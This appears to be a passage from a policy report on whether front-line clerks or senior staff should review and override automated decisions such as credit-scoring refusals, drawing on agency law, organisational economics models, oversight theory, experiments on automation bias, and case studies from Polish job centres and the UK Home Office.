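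An applicant who receives a loan agreement from a clerk may be able to hold the lender to it, even if the clerk exceeded a secret limit on their authority. Agency law gives no comparable protection to an applicant who is refused. A lender generally has no duty to lend, so it doesn't matter in agency law whether the person who refused the loan had any authority to approve it.

There is also no general rule against fettering discretion in private firms, so the lender can order its clerks to follow the score every time. A clerk who disobeys may be exceeding their actual authority. The order matters mainly because the refusals would then be solely automated under statutes such as the GDPR.

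English law comes closer to the public rules once a contract exists. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an employer had to decide whether an engineer lost at sea had killed himself, in which case his widow would receive no death benefit. A manager accepted an internal investigation's conclusion that the engineer probably had. A majority of the judges held that the decision was unreasonable because a finding of suicide needed stronger evidence. A bank that cuts an existing customer's credit limit because of a score might face a similar argument, but a new applicant has no contract to rely on.

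### Where this leaves the clerk

An organisation can usually give even a junior clerk the right to reverse a decision, and a court will usually accept its choice if the clerk is suitable. But the organisation can't assume that someone has already given the clerk that right. Hutchings describes an officer in Ipswich who signed an order that gave the council full possession and control of a man's house. The officer had neither delegated power nor relevant experience, and the committee's later approval could not make the order valid.

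Judges often let a faulty delegation stand if it made no difference to the outcome. In a dispute over a nightclub's licence, the wrong officer had passed an objection to the licensing committee, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the complaint as an "arid technicality". An applicant who proves that a clerk lacked the power to review a refusal may therefore get nothing if an authorised person would have refused too.

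The responsibility that made delegation acceptable to Lord Greene also creates the harder problem. A head of credit who must answer for every loan the clerks approve has a good reason to tell them when to approve one. If the instruction is in writing, a court can read it and decide whether it left the clerk any choice. But a clerk may also stop reversing refusals because the team leader shows disapproval each time, even though the delegation is valid and nobody has formally fettered the clerk's discretion.

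## What theories of organisation predict

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a mathematical model of the gap between formal and real authority. The gap arises in their model because a superior who knows little about a case has good reason to go along with whoever knows more.

### The model

A superior and a subordinate have to choose among several options, and at first neither knows what any of them is worth. By making an effort, the superior learns everything about the options with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. This effort reduces the superior's payoff by G(E) and the subordinate's by g(e), and both reductions rise more and more steeply as the probability of learning increases.

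The superior has formal authority. An informed superior picks the option they like best, whatever the subordinate proposes. An uninformed superior accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out very badly. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The superior's favourite option is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to the subordinate. These may be different options. If the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the superior can expect only αB, and if the superior's goes ahead, the subordinate can expect only βb. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and they are higher when the two people want similar things. The expected payoffs are:

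- Superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)
- Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

Each person keeps making an effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Differentiating each payoff with respect to that person's own effort gives two conditions:

- Superior: (1 − αe)B = G′(E)
- Subordinate: (1 − E)b = g′(e)

The left-hand sides show what knowledge is worth to the superior and the subordinate. The superior gains less from studying a case when the subordinate probably understands it already (high e) and wants a similar outcome (high α). The subordinate's knowledge matters only if the superior is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E.

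Suppose the superior is the lender's team leader, with E = 0.05, and the subordinate is a clerk, with e = 0.8. The team leader is informed about 5% of cases and decides them. In another 76% (0.95 × 0.8), only the clerk is informed and the team leader accepts the clerk's proposal, so the clerk in effect decides. In the remaining 19% (0.95 × 0.2), neither knows enough to decide. The team leader has formal authority over all of these cases, but the clerk has most of the real authority.

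### Overload and close supervision

With m subordinates, the superior's condition becomes (1 − αe)B = G′(mE), because the burden of attention depends on the total given to all of them. As m grows, the superior gives each subordinate less attention (E falls), and real authority moves to them even though nobody has delegated anything. Urgency has a similar effect in the model, because a superior with little time investigates briefly and then accepts the proposal.

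More surprisingly, Aghion and Tirole find that this can be good for the firm. If the superior studies more cases, the subordinate's work matters less often, so the subordinate does less of it. The table shows how large the effect could be under the illustrative assumption that the clerk's effort falls in proportion to the chance that the team leader is informed.

| | E = 0.05 | E = 0.5 | E = 0.9 |
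|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's chance of being informed (e) | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Team leader decides on knowledge | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Clerk in effect decides | 76% | 21% | 1% |
| Nobody informed | 19% | 29% | 9% |

When the team leader goes from studying one case in 20 to studying half of them, the share of cases that nobody understands rises from 19% to 29%. Only very thorough supervision brings it below 19%, and by then the team leader is doing the clerks' job. The lender's team leader has time for only 2.4% of refusals, far less than that would require.

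Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give its managers slightly too many subordinates, because an overloaded manager can't interfere much. Simply promising not to interfere would not be believable. But the firm in their model maximises its own payoff, and the model doesn't include the refused applicant, so an arrangement that is best for the lender could still be a poor one for applicants.

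The prediction about effort does not cover ordinary monitoring, which Aghion and Tirole contrast with their model. In ordinary monitoring, everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling money, and closer monitoring improves behaviour. A clerk who clicks "uphold" without opening the file seems closer to misconduct than to a difference of opinion. Checking that clerks open the files should therefore make them more careful, and a team leader could do this without deciding the cases again, which might make them less careful.

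If the clerk has the final say, the clerk's condition becomes (1 − βE)b = g′(e). Since β is at most 1, the left-hand side is at least as large as before, so the clerk has at least as much reason to study the case. This supports letting clerks reverse refusals themselves instead of only recommending reversal. However, the superior can then no longer stop a decision they dislike. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter little to them or on which they trust the subordinate, which would favour giving clerks control over small loans.

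They also suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates and correcting for self-censorship. If a team leader never overrules a clerk, the clerk may have real authority, or may have learned to propose only what the leader likes.

### When software makes the proposal

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and this report applies their model to software. The software takes the subordinate's place by proposing a refusal, and the clerk, who has the right to reverse it, is in the superior's position.

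With the same probabilities, the clerk decides 5% of cases from knowledge and the software in effect decides 76%. In the remaining 19%, neither has a sound basis for a decision. An uninformed subordinate in the model admits it and proposes nothing, but scoring software normally produces a score for everyone. An uninformed clerk can't tell a well-founded score from a poor one and accepts both. Of the lender's 10,000 monthly refusals, 1,900 would therefore go out without a sound basis, though some would be correct by luck.

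The superior's condition now describes how much the clerk gains by checking. Suppose α is 0.9. If the software is informed half the time, knowledge is worth 0.55B to the clerk. If it is informed 95% of the time, knowledge is worth 0.145B, about a quarter as much. A rational clerk would therefore check less, which would look like automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. The gain also depends on B, the clerk's own stake in getting the case right, which may be small if nobody ever finds out about a wrong refusal.

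The condition about the subordinate doesn't apply to software, which doesn't lose motivation when someone checks it. The case against close supervision therefore applies when a team leader rechecks the clerks' work, but not when clerks check the software.

Replacing the clerk with the head of credit would not help much, because the head of credit has less time for each case and E would probably fall. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) similarly argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

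Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model differently, with an AI taking over the superior's job of finding the best option while a human agent also looks for it. The human makes less effort as the AI improves, and may "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the human the final decision reduces this problem, for the same reason that it encourages the clerk.

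A better AI can therefore leave the firm worse off. In Athey and colleagues' worked example, suppose the human's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the firm as the best one. If the AI has the final say, it must find the answer about 89% of the time before the firm does better than with no AI. The threshold is high partly because the example assumes that a human working alone would always find the answer. No lender's clerks are that reliable, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

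*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) proposes that firms may rationally invest too little in their workers' authority over decisions made with AI. This is plausible, since a lender pays for its clerks' time while applicants bear much of the harm from wrong refusals. But the paper associates the AI's superior information with formal authority, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model real authority comes from information.

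All these models assume that an informed reviewer is right. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) dropped that assumption and tested language models as reviewers. With the power to overrule, they corrected wrong decisions but also spoiled correct ones, and the balance varied considerably between the two language models and two artificial tasks. An explicit menu of actions stopped one model from spoiling correct decisions, but it also stopped that model from making useful corrections. People may behave differently, but a clerk who reverses many refusals could have a lot of real authority and poor judgement.

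### Sending the hard cases up

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior could understand any case with enough effort. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, focuses on how an organisation divides up knowledge, since teaching everyone everything would be wasteful. In his model, production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, and specialised problem solvers deal with the rarer or harder ones. This makes sense when it is hard to work out in advance who can solve which problem. The worker tries each problem first and passes it up only if they can't solve it.

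The people higher up are there because they know things the workers don't, so seniority without that knowledge would add little.

The model suggests that the lender's clerks should handle ordinary refusals and escalate the exceptions. If they escalate 2% of the 10,000 refusals and each takes 20 minutes, the 200 cases need about 67 hours a month. The head of credit has 10 hours, enough for 30 cases, so a middle tier must take the other 170. The team leader has 40 hours, enough for 120 of those, which leaves 50 cases uncovered.

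The lender could pay an experienced clerk to spend part of the month on the leftover cases, or train the clerks to escalate less. At a 1% escalation rate, the team leader and the head of credit could handle the escalated cases between them. With no middle tier, the rate would have to be 0.3%, or about two cases a month for each of 14 clerks.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's model to staff who check the work of generative AI. People without the relevant expertise cannot tell the AI's mistakes from correct answers, so workers can check its output only within their own field. If the AI takes over routine work, the firm in the model does best with fewer but more knowledgeable front-line staff, who catch more errors themselves and take up less of the experts' time. If the AI helps the experts instead, the firm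 can employ less knowledgeable front-line staff.

Xu and colleagues also find that the number of workers per expert first falls and later rises as the AI improves, so a firm that removes its senior specialists early could be short of them when it needs them most. These results are mathematical, and credit scoring differs usefully from generative AI because a score close to the cut-off is a visible sign of doubt. But the lender's software has taken over the routine work, and the closest case in their model suggests that its clerks should be better qualified.

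Escalation can correct a mistake only if the first reviewer notices that something is wrong. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong, and the clerks find something odd in 80 of them and escalate those. Even if the team leader and the head of credit never make a mistake, the other 120 wrong refusals stand, and adding a more senior tier would not correct any of them.

Clerks may also notice an error and not report it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's withholds information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule the subordinate. If a lender's clerks rarely escalate cases, they may be capable, inattentive, or convinced that telling the team leader won't help.

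### What a reviewer needs besides permission

The economic models leave out much of what happens to a person who reviews cases all day. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to define when oversight works. Taking its main purpose to be reducing risk, they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

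- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what they could do and what would follow.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on a course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues' list of conditions includes neither rank nor competence. They leave out competence because they treat it as a mixture of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions largely cover.

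Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a setting in which others ignore the person's actions by default. A clerk whose recommendations go to a team leader who never reads them has a pseudo-option. On their definition, an unattractive option still counts as real, so a clerk who could reverse a refusal but would get into trouble for it has causal power.

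Sterz and colleagues' discussion of accountability suggests how fear could affect a reviewer's decisions. Having to explain a decision can make a reviewer more careful. But if reviewers must file a report only when they override the system, they may leave a wrong output alone because they doubt they could justify changing it. Sterz and colleagues class this as a problem of intentions. The lender could reduce it by asking for an equally short explanation when a clerk upholds a refusal.

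Seniority can also damage intentions. In one of their examples, an HR manager must both prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A head of credit with a target for loan losses would face a similar conflict, perhaps more so than a clerk without such a target.

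*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from job design research, suggesting that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Tedium also threatens self-control, because people who can't stop their minds wandering are no longer in charge of the task, and this is a real risk for someone who has to read 700 refusals a month.

The four conditions are a definition, not a finding about reviewers, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each is enough. The conditions are still more useful to a lender than "authority and competence", because a clerk who never reverses a decision may lack any one of the four, and the remedy depends on which one is missing.

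### Who takes the blame

Sterz and colleagues require the same three conditions, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, before they hold someone morally responsible. A reviewer who lacks one of them should not be blamed for a bad decision. The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that such people often are blamed. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

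One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish concludes that the operators had too little information or authority to correct the problem.

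She argues that blame falls on the "nearest human operator", who is not necessarily the lowest-ranking employee, though people sometimes read her that way. In her other main case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots took the blame, and American rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. In an office, the person nearest to an automated decision is usually a clerk, and so is often also the lowest-ranking employee. But a head of credit who signed every refusal would be just as exposed to blame.

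Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents and how the American press covered them, so it can't show how often operators are blamed for a system's failure. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians largely escaped blame. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Wrongly refused loans rarely make the news, so a clerk may have more to fear from an internal inquiry into a loan that went bad.

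*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) applies the same concern to people who approve an AI's recommendations. It argues that approval is real only if they can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise they may have to answer for results they could not control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overseeing a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash. Their employer or the public may have judged them differently.

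The head of credit's memo could therefore leave the clerks worse off. It would make them formally responsible for refusals when they had 40 seconds to read each one, and a later inquiry would find their names on every file. A record of what each clerk could see, how long they had and whether they could have changed the result would make it harder to blame them unfairly. It would also show the lender which clerks had no realistic chance to disagree with the software.

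## Experiments on power, accountability and deference to software

Giving clerks the power to override software does not guarantee that they will use it, or that using it will improve decisions. A clerk could hold the power for a year without using it, or reverse 100 refusals and be wrong about 80 of them. Experiments can test whether people override software and whether doing so improves decisions, because researchers can change one condition at a time and check the decisions against known results.

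### Hiring and lending professionals

In the summer of 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether these professionals would correct a discriminatory AI, and described the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

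The team first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had picked solved more sums or repaid more.

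One group of 460 professionals chose without software. Another 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were free to ignore the AI and often did. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

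These professionals used their power to override the AI, but this didn't make them better at picking applicants. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. The professionals earned no more with the AI than without it.

The software's bias also affected the professionals' choices. Those without software favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. A professional can reject nearly half of an AI's recommendations and still be influenced by its grades in enough of the other choices to change who gets hired.

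Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. They also found that people overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred.

The experiment is less informative about a clerk handling a real credit file. The professionals saw only the information the software used, so they couldn't phone an applicant to ask about a missed payment. No manager reviewed their decisions. Because everyone had the final say, the experiment can't show what would have happened if some had lacked it.

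### The pull of the employer's interests

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. They report that these professionals generally put their employer's perspective first and would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One, who worked in finance in Germany, said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

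Another German finance professional described a workplace where staff could override an AI's risk assessment if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer. Interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

The finding about company interests is much weaker evidence than the experimental results it often appears alongside. It comes from 13 people who volunteered to talk. The study did not randomly assign some professionals to prioritise profit and others fairness, so it can't measure how much an employer's priorities change what reviewers do. The payment rule may also have mattered, because it rewarded everyone for picking productive or trustworthy applicants but not for being fair.

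If the pull is real, a more senior reviewer would probably feel it too.

### Advice that fits what people already think

Some earlier experiments suggest that reviewers defer selectively. In a 2023 paper cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

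In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction. A later experiment with civil servants didn't find this effect of ethnicity. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

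Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software. In *‘Just like I thought’*, they report that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect how much the officers trusted them.

Experienced staff are more likely to catch the software's errors when those errors look odd to them. A clerk who sees a refusal for someone with a steady job and no debts will probably question it. But if the software wrongly refuses the sort of applicant the clerk already considers risky, the clerk has no reason to look further. Giving that clerk more authority wouldn't help, because the clerk doesn't want to change the decision.

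### Answering for the result

Employers can also change what reviewers have to answer for. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes how psychologists in the 1990s tested whether this would reduce automation bias in simulated flight tasks, with students in one experiment and commercial pilots in another. They looked for errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation hasn't flagged it, and errors of commission, in which people follow the automation when it is wrong.

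Burdick, Skitka and colleagues presented accountability as a possible remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). In fuller results that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

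This finding is weak evidence that employers should cultivate a feeling of accountability, because the researchers hadn't assigned the feeling at random and found the pattern only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Professional pilots may also have felt responsible before the experiment began, which would have left little room for an added demand for accountability to make a difference.

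The student result is probably less promising for the imaginary lender than it looks. In a flight simulator, the researchers know about every error, including those nobody acted on. A lender mostly learns of errors when a reversal ends in default. If it judges its clerks' accuracy on those cases alone, they could start deferring to every refusal, the opposite of what the student experiment found. To copy the experiment properly, the lender would have to check a sample of upheld refusals as closely as it checks reversals.

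### Freedom to change a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) provide the clearest evidence on the freedom to alter software's output in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked people to predict American high school seniors' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

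In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts. Most of them had to decide beforehand whether to rely on the model or on their own judgement. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, only 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely.

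A second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed over the model's forecasts before they would choose to use it. Of those who couldn't adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move each forecast by 10 or by 5 percentiles. Even a very small adjustment was enough to make the model more popular, as 68% of those who could move each forecast by only 2 percentiles chose it.

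On average, participants changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those with a limit of 10 moved them by 5.0, those with a limit of 5 by 2.6, and those with a limit of 2 by 1.3.

Neither study shows whether people's adjustments improved the model's forecasts. People who could make adjustments did forecast better than those who couldn't, but this was because more of them used the model instead of their own judgement. The third study, with 818 people online, separated the effect of adjusting the forecasts from the effect of choosing the model by making everyone use the model for the first ten forecasts. Some had to accept its forecasts unaltered, some could adjust them by up to 10, and some could change them as much as they liked.

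On this task, people who had to accept the model's forecasts made significantly smaller errors than those who could change them freely. Errors in the group allowed limited adjustments fell between the two, but were not clearly different from either.

Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
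| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own judgement alone | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so some of these differences may be due to the kind of people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly assigned whether each person was offered limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall.

Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to persuade people to use good algorithms, and a little freedom did that well. For someone who hopes that reviewers will challenge bad algorithms, the same result is uncomfortable. Among people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. An override button could make clerks more comfortable with a score without making them any better at spotting when it is wrong. (The group that couldn't adjust the model had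 also received no feedback on its own forecasts, which might explain part of the gap.)

The participants weren't professionals, and they had no information about the students that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments might improve forecasts when people have important information that the algorithm doesn't. A clerk who has just learned that an applicant's missed payments happened during a hospital stay has such information.

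### Tests with working lenders

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores to firms that sell goods on credit. They gave a randomly chosen half of these firms an on-screen slider to adjust the score using their own judgement.

*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that late payment fell more and orders were bigger after lenders changed the recommended credit line. This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the maths scores. The most likely reason is that a supplier knows things about its regular customers that a credit model doesn't, though the stakes and the people were different too.

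The slider made firms' power to change the recommended amount more visible and easier to use, but it did not give them that power. *Technology is changing lending* points out that firms without the slider could also depart from the recommendation. The result therefore supports the Dutch regulator's worry about the manager who doesn't know how to correct the monitoring software more than it supports granting authority by memo.

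ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, on how loan officers used their existing discretion when they received AI recommendations. Officers whom the lender encouraged to evaluate the advice critically made more accurate and fairer decisions than those who accepted it automatically. Team leaders could start giving such encouragement immediately and with little effort, but it may work only if officers believe it. A team leader who praises scepticism but then queries every reversal would soon undo its effect.

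*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's advice when they used more soft information, such as impressions that are hard to put into a database, and less when their interests differed from the company's. This wasn't an experiment, so the officers or loans may have differed in other ways. The result still fits the contrast between the slider and the maths scores, and suggests considering what a reviewer knows that the software doesn't before deciding how much power to give them.

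All of these lending results concern the lender's money at least as much as the applicant's interests. Better repayment doesn't show that reviewers approved applicants the software had wrongly refused.

### Rank, approval and fear of punishment

None of these experiments randomly varied the reviewer's rank. None tested the effect of requiring a superior's approval, threatening punishment for overriding, or requiring reviewers to justify disagreement in writing. A lender would learn most about whether its clerks can do the reviewer's job from experiments that varied these conditions.

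There are reasons to expect such conditions to matter. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites psychological research that traces automation bias partly to organisational and motivational factors, which the organisation using the system controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm anyone's career where managers measure throughput. That advice is sensible, but it isn't a test of what happens when overriding does harm careers.

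General research on when subordinates tell their superiors about problems could fill part of the gap. It is most relevant where a clerk has to take every disagreement to the team leader, since the clerk is then challenging a person who controls their appraisal. It is less relevant where clerks can reverse a refusal alone, because contradicting software isn't the same as contradicting a boss, unless the boss chose the software and is known to be proud of it. A clerk who is willing to speak up may also be wrong about most of the concerns they raise.

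The lender could run the missing experiment by adapting the Dutch regulator's mystery shopping. It could plant 100 refusals, 50 of them wrong, and require a randomly chosen group of clerks to get approval for every reversal. If clerks reversed none of the refusals, 50 outcomes would be correct.

Suppose two groups of clerks review the same set of refusals, 50 of which are correct. Clerks who need approval reverse 10 wrong refusals and 2 correct ones, which gives 58 correct outcomes, the 10 they fixed and the 48 they rightly left alone. Clerks who can act alone reverse 30 wrong refusals and 10 correct ones, which gives 70. Here, the power to act alone led to more reversals and better results. But if the second group had reversed 30 wrong refusals and 35 correct ones, it would have finished with 45 correct outcomes, fewer than the 50 it would have had with no review. A lender that counted only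 reversals would still have thought this group the most successful.

Rank itself is harder to test this way, because a lender can't promote clerks to manager just for an experiment. Comparing its clerks with its managers would mix up the effect of rank with those of experience, workload and whatever got the managers promoted. But the lender could randomly vary some of what usually comes with rank, such as freedom from countersignature, a lighter caseload or a bonus that doesn't depend on defaults, and see which of these changes what clerks do.

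## What happened when front-line and senior staff reviewed

Organisations have had people of very different rank review automated decisions, from job centre advisers to doctors. The effect of rank is harder to isolate in their records than in experiments, because the software, the stakes and the workload also differed. But the records cover conditions the experiments left out, such as managers who disliked overrides and software that logged every override.

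### Job centre advisers in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. An adviser interviewed each person and ticked answers to 16 questions, the system filled in eight more from its records, and a formula produced the profile. About a third of people were put in the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all the usual programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

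Advisers could change the profile. According to ministry figures in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 49.3% of advisers had changed a profile at least once, but advisers had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. So about half of them knew how to make a change but rarely did.

Advisers had little time for each interview. Interviews lasted an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and most took four minutes or less in 2015. Each adviser was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and one understaffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day.

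Changing a profile also took more work than accepting it. The adviser had to type a justification, and a message warned that the system recorded every change. Accepting the software's result needed no justification (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite the time this took and the chance that the ministry would check the change as reasons for the advisers' reluctance.

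AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, local managers in some places discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. If those managers had done the reviews instead, the reviewers would still have had much the same fear.

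The ministry had no direct authority over the job centres, which belonged to local government, but it could influence them through legislation and the software it supplied. The green warning appeared on every adviser's screen without going through a manager.

Advisers also worked around the software in ways that did not appear in the override figures. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) draws on interviews, documents and statistics. It found that advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it instead. The questionnaire had no box for homelessness, for example, so an adviser might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Some made sure that a homeless person was put in the third profile whatever the score, so the adviser decided the outcome, though this hardly benefited the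 homeless person.

Practice also varied between offices. Niklas reports that the computer made the final decision in many areas, but was only one part of a broader assessment in others. The advisers had the same job, software and formal power, so their rank can't explain the difference. Sztandar-Sztanderska's later study, *How Context Matters* (2025), attributes the quality of front-line oversight to policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology.

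### What an override rate can show

An override rate of 0.58% looks damning, but its meaning depends on how often the software was wrong. The share of errors that reviewers correct is:

override rate × share of overrides that were right ÷ error rate

Suppose the lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 500 (5%) of them wrongly, and the clerks reverse 60 (0.6%) of the refusals. Even if all 60 reversals are right, they correct only 12% of the errors and leave 440 applicants wrongly refused. If only 0.5% of the refusals are wrong, the same 60 reversals could correct all 50 errors.

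| System's error rate | Most errors corrected if reviewers change 0.6% | Most errors corrected if reviewers change 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 60% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 80% |
| 20% | 3% | 20% |

The second column matters for Poland because Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections at "below 4 per cent", which is much less precise than 0.58%. At an error rate of 5%, the advisers could have corrected at most 12% of errors using the 0.58% figure, and up to 80% using the 4% figure.

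Frequent overrides can also introduce errors. If software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers change 20% of its decisions, at least three-quarters of their changes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Nobody can calculate an error rate for the Polish system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without statistically analysing what people needed or their chances of finding work. A profile could be unfair or unhelpful, but there was no measured outcome to check it against.

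The ministry later changed the target to 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. That is about 17 times the share that advisers changed, using the lower figure for corrections. The officials who adjusted the formula had far more influence on who got help than the advisers who met the applicants.

Job centres seem to have disagreed with the software more than the 0.58% figure suggests. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government agreed to scrap it after the constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the ministry, should have specified what data the system used.

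### Reasons for saying no

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on. Staff accept or reject each recommendation. In an explanation that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes, the Home Office says that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool".

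The absence of targets counts in its favour, but rejecting a recommendation can still take more work than accepting it. PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* reports that, according to training materials, caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

Privacy International, the campaign group behind that disclosure, sent its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the ICO on 18 August 2025. The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, used in reviews of people whom the Home Office tracks electronically. Privacy International points out that staff have more time to change a decision to reject a recommendation than a decision to accept one.

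In a statement that Privacy International published, lawyers for some of the migrants say officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons, as one would expect if the form doesn't ask for them. The lack of recorded reasons makes it hard for the Home Office to prove that anyone thought about the case and impossible for critics to prove that nobody did.

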